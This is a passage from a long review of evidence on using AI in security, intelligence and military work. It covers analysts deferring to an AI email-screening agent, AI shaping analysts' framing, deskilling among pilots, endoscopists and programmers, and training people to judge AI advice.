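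Their trust was reasonable. Of 1,000 emails that such an agent labels safe, 950 are safe and 50 are malicious. At the rates in the table, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would raise about 200 fewer false alarms than those who did not, and miss about 14 more malicious emails. That is a good trade if a missed attack does less than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm. Analysts in the experiment earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for recognising a safe one, so they scored better by deferring to the agent. On a military network, where a single email can let an intruder in, a missed attack could do far more harm.

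Bono concludes instead that analysts need not look at the emails the agent labels safe, since they will mostly agree with it anyway. Under that arrangement, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many when the agent was 80% accurate and a fifth of the emails were malicious.

Bono also concludes that this efficiency comes without reducing protection, but the results do not quite support that. With an 80% accurate agent, the share of malicious emails caught fell from 79% to 70%, or by four points after adjusting for the analysts' experience. The drop was not statistically significant. However, Bono set out to test whether the share would stay within about three points of the manual rate, and the study was too small to rule out a larger drop. Under his arrangement, nobody would see the malicious emails that the agent wrongly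 cleared, and analysts working without the agent caught 83% of those.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a 2023 Microsoft trial with 149 novices. Those given a GPT-4 assistant were 7% more accurate and about 26% faster than those without it. The survey also covers a ten-month field study in which 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries. The most common use, at 31%, was to ask what a computer command did, and only some of the analysts kept using the model regularly. They used it mostly to understand what they were looking at and made the important decisions themselves.

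More recent interviews suggest that this caution has lasted, though it is under pressure. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. They used to worry mainly about false alarms, but as they delegated more to AI they worried more about undetected attacks. They also felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt the tools. These are opinions, but they fit the errors Bono measured.

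### How AI shapes an assessment before the analyst judges it

Bono estimates that 83% of the productivity gain came from the agent choosing which emails the analysts looked at, and 17% from its verdicts and explanations.

Debora Pfaff (2026) argues in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that generative AI can influence how intelligence analysts reason at every stage of their work. Pfaff teaches at the National Intelligence University, which educates US intelligence staff, and published this research note, which reports no measurements, in the CIA's journal in June. Earlier technology, Pfaff writes, mostly gave analysts more data and left the reasoning to them, while generative AI also affects how they frame a problem and which explanations they consider. Pfaff worries that its confident prose will make weak hypotheses look strong and draw analysts towards the most common interpretation.

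Pfaff bases part of the argument on the claim that AI cannot think, citing statements from language models that they cannot generate new knowledge. Such statements are poor evidence of what a model can do. But the argument does not need this claim, since even a simple search engine can influence an analyst through which results it ranks first.

In the Khan Shaykhun case, for example, an analyst might ask, "How did Syrian aircraft drop the gas?" The question assumes one side's account is true, so a search tool will look for passages that describe an air attack. The Bundeswehr tool gave consistent answers to two differently worded questions about the American strike, but the trap questions showed that it could not handle a false assumption.

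The choice of sources also affects an analyst's conclusions. Suppose nine of 12 reports support one explanation and three support another. An analyst who reads four at random has about a one-in-four chance of missing all three reports that support the second explanation. A tool that ranks reports by how closely they match a question framed around the first explanation makes this more likely. The analyst may then weigh the evidence they saw correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, and a reviewer who checks only the cited sources will not find the error.

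Summaries can also hide that several reports share one origin. Suppose an analyst thinks two explanations equally likely, and a report is three times as likely to appear if the first explanation is true. Three independent reports raise the probability of that explanation to 96%. If all three repeat the same original, the probability rises only to 75%. A summary that mentions "three reports" without tracing their sources leaves the analyst to assume they are independent.

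AI could also correct this kind of error. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by a Washington think tank and an Australian partner, points out that analysts who gather evidence by hand are likely to miss an important item that contradicts their argument. An assistant that searches more widely might find it. People also frame problems out of habit, like the airman in the Air Force trials who automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite would do. Nobody has yet measured whether AI makes analysts' assessments more one-sided or less.

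Analysts' performance may depend on when the AI enters the work. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director said that its planned AI co-workers would not think for analysts but would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. An analyst who starts from such a draft has to notice what it left out. Under IARPA's *REASON* programme, the analyst would write a draft first, and the software would then suggest further evidence and show which alternative explanations have the strongest support. That order keeps the analyst's first view independent, but the programme's description gives only an aim, not results.

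### What supports the proposed tradecraft?

Pfaff proposes that agencies require analysts to record what the AI contributed, protect dissent, use several models and audit the results. Pfaff also recommends teaching analysts about AI's limits. Bono's trial suggests that telling them how accurate an AI is will not be enough, because analysts who knew the agent's error rate still missed nearly half of the attacks it had wrongly cleared.

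Analysts seem to want records, but the records take time to make. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2022) presents CISpaces, a system that uses formal rules of argument and no language model. An analyst draws a diagram linking evidence to competing hypotheses, and the software tracks the source of each item and works out which hypotheses still hold. In a worked example, it traced one claim to a year-old report, which ruled out one of three explanations. A similar check might have helped the staff who planned the Minab strike.

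Six British and American analysts watched a ten-minute video about CISpaces and filled in a questionnaire. They agreed that tracking sources was very important, and one pointed out that a single item reported in different ways can look like several. Another said that building the system's diagrams would "increase the time required tenfold". None of the six had used the system, so the study records only what they expected of it, although Toniolo and colleagues present the results as a sign that their methods improve performance.

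Software can log prompts automatically, with much less work than drawing a diagram by hand. The log would still not reveal the selection problem unless it also listed the documents the tool retrieved and those it passed over. Telling readers that AI wrote a passage may affect how they treat it, since labels changed people's behaviour in both the aircraft test and the experiment on managers checking documents. Neither experiment shows that such a label improves judgements.

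The evidence for protecting dissent is mostly indirect. Averaging in a second opinion tends to improve a judgement if that opinion is independent, and having a person and an AI decide separately, with a second person breaking ties, did well on past forecasting data. Both suggest that a devil's advocate should work from the original reports before seeing the AI's draft, because a colleague who starts from the draft takes on its framing and choice of sources. Dissent also takes staff time. In 2024 SCSP recommended that agencies look for savings in the review process, which it said has "a heavy amount of human redundancy", though Pfaff wants to keep some of that redundancy.

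Forecasting research offers some support for using several models. *From Prediction to Foresight* reports that groups of language models have sometimes matched superforecasters. The gain depends on the models making different mistakes. If three models each miss a contrary report 20% of the time, independently of one another, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all search the same database and the report isn't in it, all three will miss it. An agency would gain more from giving the models different sources than from buying a third model to read the same ones.

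Audits have the most direct support because researchers have already used similar checks to find errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on building an AI assistant inside a security operations centre, describes an earlier study in which 18 analysts compared summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that AI wrote alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with AI took less effort and were easier to read. An agency could audit its reviewers by planting errors, as Bono did, and counting how many they catch.

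Such an audit could be small. If 5% of an agency's AI-assisted reports contain a serious omission, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the auditors still have to recognise the omission. No study has yet shown that analysts do better work after an audit. But auditors can check whether the cited reports support what the analyst wrote, even before anyone knows whether the judgement was right.

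## Do people lose skills when AI does part of their work?

An auditor can recognise a serious omission in a report only if they know how to do at least a good part of the analysis. The same is true of an officer who approves a course of action. If AI does that work every day, people may gradually become less able to check it.

People use the word "deskilling" for several processes. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and it affects experts who once did the job by hand. Beginners may never form the skill, because the AI does the work that would have taught them. People at any level may also put in less effort while using the AI, without having lost any ability.

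When an enemy jams a system, an expert whose skill has decayed will be slow and make mistakes, but should recover with practice. A beginner who has always used the tool would have to learn the skill for the first time. When the system is running but wrong, low effort by the operator is a more immediate danger than lost skill, because even skilled operators miss errors they don't look for.

A reviewer needs only some of the skills of the person who used to do the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) list debugging, reading code and understanding the underlying concepts as the abilities that matter for checking AI-written code, and expect remembering exact syntax to matter less. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that continued use of AI agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them.

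Ordinary performance figures can hide a loss of skill. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and an operator accepts all its right answers and corrects half its mistakes. Together they are right 97.5% of the time. If the operator's skill fades and they correct only 30% of the mistakes, the figure falls to 96.5%, a drop few commanders would notice. But if the operator's accuracy without the system has also fallen from 80% to 65%, they will make 350 errors in 1,000 decisions instead of 200 when the system goes down.

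### Airline pilots without their automation

Aviation researchers have studied this problem the longest. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. Most of the 16 could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft without the autopilot, although only two ever practised with all the automation off.

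The pilots did much worse when navigating without the computer. Seven missed or misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum height. Only one pilot completed the sequence without any of the errors the researchers described. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. They had not forgotten the procedures, since they could still operate the older radio-navigation equipment.

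The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly switched off the warnings. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning activated. An operator can therefore notice a problem without being able to identify it.

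The study has no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had flown without automation, so it can't prove that they had forgotten anything. Some of the tasks may always have been hard. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at tasks such as recalling procedures, visualising the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations. Most of what planners and analysts do is closer to these tasks than to hand-eye work.

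Pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them otherwise. Another possible explanation is that less careful pilots both daydream more and navigate worse, with or without automation.

### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence on AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and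 in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

The centres switched the AI on or off by date, so the doctors kept practising without it, in 47% of their colonoscopies. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. If AI did cause the drop, reduced attention is a more likely reason than skill decay. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

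AI may not have caused the drop. The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before the centres introduced it. A change in the patients or working conditions would explain why both rates were lower. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, for example, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might explain the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases.

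A later trial in Norway did not find a loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
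| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but they apparently learned nothing lasting from it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were no better after using AI than before.

This is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have masked a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their trial tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish study tested them during a period when they were still using it on other days. They suggest that any loss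 may be temporary. If so, a unit that lost its system for months might regain its skills in that time, but an afternoon would probably be too short.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

### Beginners who learn with AI

The evidence on beginners comes from randomised experiments, so it is better at showing cause. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

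The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them to debug.

The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
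| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the AI, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen better methods. Still, developers who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who handed it everything. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of skill to be greater with newer agents that need less input from the user. They did the work under a research programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, so they had no commercial reason to find harm.

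A much larger experiment suggests that the design of the tool matters as much as the user. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice and had no detectable deficit in the exam.

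### Less effort

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested something close to a system failure. People solved fraction problems with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, then lost access to it without warning with three problems left. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of these last problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

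That gap was probably overstated, because the researchers excluded people who did badly in the first part, where AI could hide weak performance. A second experiment with 585 people avoided this problem by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those without AI. People chose for themselves whether to ask for answers or hints, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. It also can't separate lower effort from lack of practice, since someone who lets the AI do 11 fraction problems gets less practice. Participants earned the same fee however well they did and could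 skip problems without penalty, so they had less reason to keep trying than a soldier on watch.

### There is no direct military evidence

No published study appears to have measured whether soldiers, cyber defenders or intelligence analysts become worse at their jobs without AI after working with it. Concern that they might is based mostly on the research above. An essay in Just Security applies the Polish findings to analysts and diplomats. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, warns of "intellectual atrophy" among officers who let AI frame problems and generate options. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist, told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026) that language models could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. Debora Pfaff worries partly that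 junior analysts will have fewer of the exchanges with mentors through which they learn judgement.

These concerns are reasonable, but the research supports some better than others. Searching a colonoscopy video for a small growth resembles searching drone footage for a vehicle, and tracking an aircraft's position resembles following an air battle. Nothing in the colonoscopy or aviation studies is much like judging a foreign leader's intentions. The comparison with junior programmers is probably the most useful for agencies, because programmers and analysts both have to understand material that an AI could process for them.

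### Does the loss matter, and will it last?

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. Armed forces have dropped many manual methods without regret, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls deskilling a "contested first signal", while a large body of research on earlier technologies points the other way. A military skill is worth the training time if a unit must keep working when the system fails, or if someone needs the skill to check the system's output. A staff that could wait two hours for its slide-formatting tool to come back doesn't need to practise formatting slides.

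AI can also teach. Fan describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. In another trial with 968 people, participants practised supportive conversation while an AI assessed their attempts, and improved by almost one standard deviation. In both cases the person did much of the thinking, whereas the tools that armed forces buy to save time usually take over much of it.

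Several experiments found no harm. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one in which AI helped people while they used it and left them neither better nor worse afterwards. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an assistant did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and less educated participants did modestly better. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the result shows that they remembered the answer, not that they could solve a new problem.

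Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they reveal little about skills that people use for years. A dip in performance after ten minutes with a chatbot might vanish by the next morning, or such dips might add up over several years. Fan mentions one longer test, in which 120 people studied either with a chatbot or in the usual way and took a surprise test 45 days later. The chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. This is a reason to take the loss seriously for people who are still learning, but the evidence that experts lose established skills because of AI is much weaker.

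### Regular practice without AI

The obvious remedy is to have people do the work by hand from time to time. Around 2009, the US Army's Field Artillery School began to teach less of the manual method of aiming guns with charts, because its software had become reliable and much faster. The school put manual work back into all its courses after electronic warfare shut down such systems in Crimea and Ukraine, according to the U.S. Army's *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'*. Trainees do everything by hand until their instructors are satisfied that they understand the basics, before moving to the software, according to Army Times' *Tech’s nice, but to fire artillery’s big guns soldiers must break out* (2019). Instructors can then switch the software off during an exercise and have trainees continue with charts.

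This order of teaching fits the evidence on beginners and the 1971 finding that well-learned skills, at least hand-eye ones, last longer. The school's assistant commandant, Col. Samuel Saine, said the change had made soldiers more proficient because they better understood how everything worked together, according to DVIDS (2019), the US military's media service. He gave no measurements, and the software calculates and passes on fire missions, a much narrower job than a language model's.

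Nobody has established how often people need to practise to keep their skills. Cognitive flying skills deteriorated significantly within four months of complete inactivity, yet US rules let pilots go six months before they lose the right to fly on instruments. That suggests practising more often than twice a year. But an analyst who uses AI every day is not inactive, and may keep some skills by checking its work closely. Monthly practice would be a sensible starting point, and an agency could adjust it once it had test results.

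What people practise matters too. Many of the 747 pilots sometimes flew with the autopilot off but kept the flight director on, a display that shows which control movements to make. Casner and colleagues think this is probably not enough to keep instrument-scanning skills sharp. Similarly, an analyst who writes a report by hand from documents that an AI selected doesn't practise searching. The pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers suggest that these pilots' training covered only a few familiar failures. Exercises should therefore vary the failures, and include systems that keep running but give bad answers as well as systems that stop working.

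Doctors in the Polish study worked without AI about half the time, so if AI did cause the fall in detection, unaided work alone may not be enough to maintain skills. But the doctors got no special feedback on the days they worked without AI. Operators who practise on old cases with known answers can find out at once what they missed, and no patient or soldier depends on the result.

Practicing on old cases also makes it easier to control how much time manual work takes. In the Air Force's third planning sprint, people took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action and the software took under a minute. If a staff produced one plan in ten by hand, ten plans would take about 28 minutes instead of ten, and the slow plan might hold up a real operation. An hour of practice a week would take up 2.5% of each planner's 40-hour week and leave time for three plans. As AI gets faster, requiring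 people to do a fixed share of live work by hand would slow that work by a larger proportion, while the practice would still take an hour a week. For flying, Casner and colleagues say there is good evidence that ordinary computer simulators might maintain cognitive skills, and these would be cheaper to use than real equipment.

No trial has yet tested whether regular practice without AI prevents the loss of skill that people fear AI will cause. An agency could run one by testing its staff before a new tool arrives, randomly assigning some of them to monthly practice without it, and testing everyone again without the tool six months later. The first test has to come before the tool arrives because the agency can't measure people's original skill afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, the agency would have to score about 820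 cases before and 820 after, and more if each person handled many of them.

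## Which training helps individuals judge AI advice?

Practice without AI can preserve operators' ability to do a job by hand, but it can't teach them when to overrule an AI system because it gives them no advice to judge. Researchers have tested several ways to teach that skill, mostly with students and doctors. None of the trials below compared trained and untrained soldiers or intelligence analysts.

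Good training should make people accept more of an AI's correct advice and less of its wrong advice. If they accept more of both or less of both, they have probably just become more trusting or more suspicious.

### Scoring a practice session

Suppose a trainee works through 40 old cases whose answers are now known. Each case has two possible answers, such as friendly or hostile. The trainee writes down an answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. The AI is right in 32 cases and wrong in eight.

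| | Trainee accepts the advice | Trainee rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (32 cases)** | 28 (correct use) | 4 (algorithm aversion) |
| **AI wrong (8 cases)** | 4 (automation bias) | 4 (correct rejection) |

The trainee accepted the AI's advice in 32 of 40 cases, or 80%, and the AI was also right 80% of the time. Very different trainees could have the same acceptance rate, so an instructor can't conclude from this match that the trainee trusts the AI the right amount.

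| Trainee | Right advice accepted (of 32) | Wrong advice accepted (of 8) | Share of all advice accepted | Right final answers (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trainee above | 28 | 4 | 80% | 32 |
| A perfect judge | 32 | 0 | 80% | 40 |
| The worst judge with the same rate | 24 | 8 | 80% | 24 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 32 | 8 | 100% | 32 |
| A general sceptic | 20 | 2 | 55% | 26 |

A better measure of judgement is the gap between the share of right advice a person accepts and the share of wrong advice they accept. For the trainee above, it is 87.5% minus 50%, or 37.5 points. It is 100 points for the perfect judge and zero for someone who accepts everything. The sceptic's gap is also 37.5 points, so the sceptic is no better than the trainee at telling good advice from bad. The sceptic accepts less of both and loses six right answers as a result.

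Real data can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting AI advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5%, close to the ideal rate of 25%, but more than two-thirds of those overrides rejected right advice. Participants accepted about 72% of the right advice but also 61% of the wrong advice. At best they were right in 64% of trials, whereas accepting all the advice would have made them right in 75%. Changing the presentation affected how much advice people accepted but did not help them tell right advice from wrong.

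The trainee's first answers provide more information. Suppose they were right in 27 of the 40 cases and differed from the AI's in 15. The AI was right in ten of those 15, and the trainee switched to its answer in six of the ten. The trainee was right in the other five, but switched in one. The two therefore already agreed in 25 of the 32 "acceptances", and the AI's advice caused only one of the four errors that the table labels automation bias. This trainee lost four right answers by rejecting the AI's advice and one by accepting it, so a warning about automation bias would teach them the wrong lesson.

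One session is too short to certify a trainee. Catching four of eight mistakes is statistically consistent with a true catch rate from about 16% to 84%. Ten sessions with the same result would narrow that range to roughly 39% to 61%. Including more wrong advice in each session would narrow the range faster, but trainees might then learn to expect a worse system than the one they will use.

### Teaching people how AI fails

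AI literacy means knowing what an AI system can do, how it fails and how to check its output. Instructors typically teach it by explaining how language models produce text and why fluent text can be wrong, sometimes with exercises in writing prompts. The idea is that people who expect errors will look for them.

Questionnaires are an easy way to measure the results of training. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model going through its training then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group. Those ratings may not predict how they would handle advice. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) found that pupils' reports of their own understanding of AI did not reliably predict how they used it or how well they did.

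Clerc and colleagues found that teaching changed behaviour. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school attended a two-hour workshop. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. The two groups accepted good prompts at similar rates (74.4% and 79.2%). After using an incomplete prompt, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59% of the time and the others 28%. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. These results are close to what good training should achieve, but the difference between the workshop's effects on incomplete and good prompts was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned whole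 classes, not individuals, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. If those were the weaker pupils, the workshop would seem more effective than it was.

A much longer course did not protect doctors from wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 doctors had taken 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

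Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received some with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the other three. The trial shows that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of teaching, but without an untrained group it can't show whether the teaching reduced that bias.

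Doctors with AI training can also fail to use good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who used only conventional resources. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so they must have rejected some of its right answers or never asked for them.

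A short warning can make people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a language model instructed to change their political views. Some first read a warning that such models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. Their views moved about half as far as those of people who saw no warning. Such a warning could help analysts, whom an adversary may try to influence. However, this result doesn't show whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones.

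### Letting trainees see the system fail

People seem to learn more from seeing a system fail than from being told that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, then offered a diagnosis and a repair plan, which the students could check against the instruments. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during practice.

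In the test, the aid worked for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. When the aid missed another fault later, 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked it. The first group had learned from one failure during the test what the second had learned in practice, but in a real operations room, learning it that way would have meant missing a fault.

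The training did not reduce commission errors. The aid's last diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment at the same laboratory had the opposite result. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the instruments more closely while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function people will rely on. An analyst who has seen a tool invent a source may start checking its citations but not look for documents it failed to retrieve.

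In a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation* by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 88 engineering students used a similar aid that gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid make a mistake before followed the diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it make one at the start of the session.

The effect on behaviour lasted longer than the effect on trust. Students' trust in the aid dropped sharply after it made an early mistake and recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Yet these students kept checking 97% of the relevant readings throughout, compared with 92% among those who had seen no mistake. The session lasted only two hours, so it is unclear whether the habit would last through a month of good advice.

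Reichenbach and colleagues also examined why the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had done so. Six had not checked all the relevant readings. Four had looked at all of them but could not report them correctly, and one had noticed the contradiction but followed the aid anyway. Training that only gets people to open the right screens will not help those who, like these four, look at the readings but cannot report them correctly. Training could instead require trainees to state what the evidence shows before they accept the advice.

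These results seem to conflict with a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If "prevented" means eliminated, the review may still be right, as two students followed a wrong diagnosis even after seeing an earlier one. But a fall from nine to two is still useful. Both experiments were small and used students and an aid far simpler than a language model.

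Practising with a system only when it works well may make people more likely to over-rely on it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A vendor's demonstration in which everything works is therefore a poor substitute for training.

### Repeated decisions with feedback

Planted failures show trainees that a system can be wrong, while practice with feedback is meant to teach them when to expect errors. The trainee decides a case, sees the AI's answer and then learns the correct one. After enough cases, trainees should notice the types on which the AI does badly.

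*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a careful version of this training. Software first searches past cases for groups in which either the person or the AI does better, and a language model describes each group. The trainee then takes a short lesson on each group. They answer an example with the AI's help and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the general rule, such as relying on the AI for clear daytime images, and browse more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

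Trainees also get a card that summarises the AI's record. For an AI that looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, the card showed that it was right 78% of the time overall, 90% when the image contained more than five traffic lights and 62% when it contained one to four. People alone averaged 72%. The card shows how much the AI's accuracy varies between images, but people can't easily apply this rule, because someone trying to find out whether a picture contains a traffic light doesn't know how many there are. Rules about things the operator can see, such as the weather or the type of report, are more useful.

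*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that lessons on an AI's errors made people more accurate at classifying images with its help, but not at answering exam questions with GPT-3.5. In a test on errors with known patterns, the paper's method for describing the language model's weak spots recovered those patterns only moderately well, and asking a stronger model to describe them generally worked better.

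They also argue that team accuracy is the wrong test, because a trainee may learn that the AI is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it. So they taught 20 people where the model was weak and tested whether they could predict its failures. Eighteen improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But the study had no untrained group, people saw the same questions before and after the lesson, and the participants were doctoral students in the researchers' field and their friends. Commanders also care about the final decision, and knowing that the tool is probably wrong helps only if the analyst can do better or pass the case to someone who can.

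Berger and colleagues' re-analysis found that studies that gave people the correct answers tended to have better results, but none of them randomized feedback. Such studies are also rare. In a review of 124 studies of decisions made with AI, cited in the re-analysis, only six gave feedback on outcomes. The method has a strong rationale but surprisingly little direct evidence. In national security, many correct answers never become known. Trainers can use old cases, but only ones that were not in the language model's training data, because otherwise the model will look better than it is.

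### Training against cognitive bias

Some training targets people's reasoning in general, not their use of AI. IARPA, the intelligence research agency, funded the best-known example, the computer games and videos tested in *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015). The games and videos teach people about six biases in intelligence work, including confirmation bias (seeking and favouring evidence that fits one's existing beliefs) and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information considered).

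The videos lasted about 30 minutes and explained three biases, gave examples and suggested remedies, such as considering alternative explanations. The games took about an hour and made players fall into the biases first. At the end of each level, players saw how biased their decisions had been and practised doing better. Everyone took a test of bias before the training, straight afterwards, and eight or 12 weeks later. City, University of London published the average reductions.

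| Biases taught | Game, straight afterwards | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Video, straight afterwards | Video, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking oneself less biased than others, confirmation bias, blaming character for what circumstances caused | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Anchoring, assuming that others think as one does, judging probability by resemblance | 32% | 24% | 25% | 19% |

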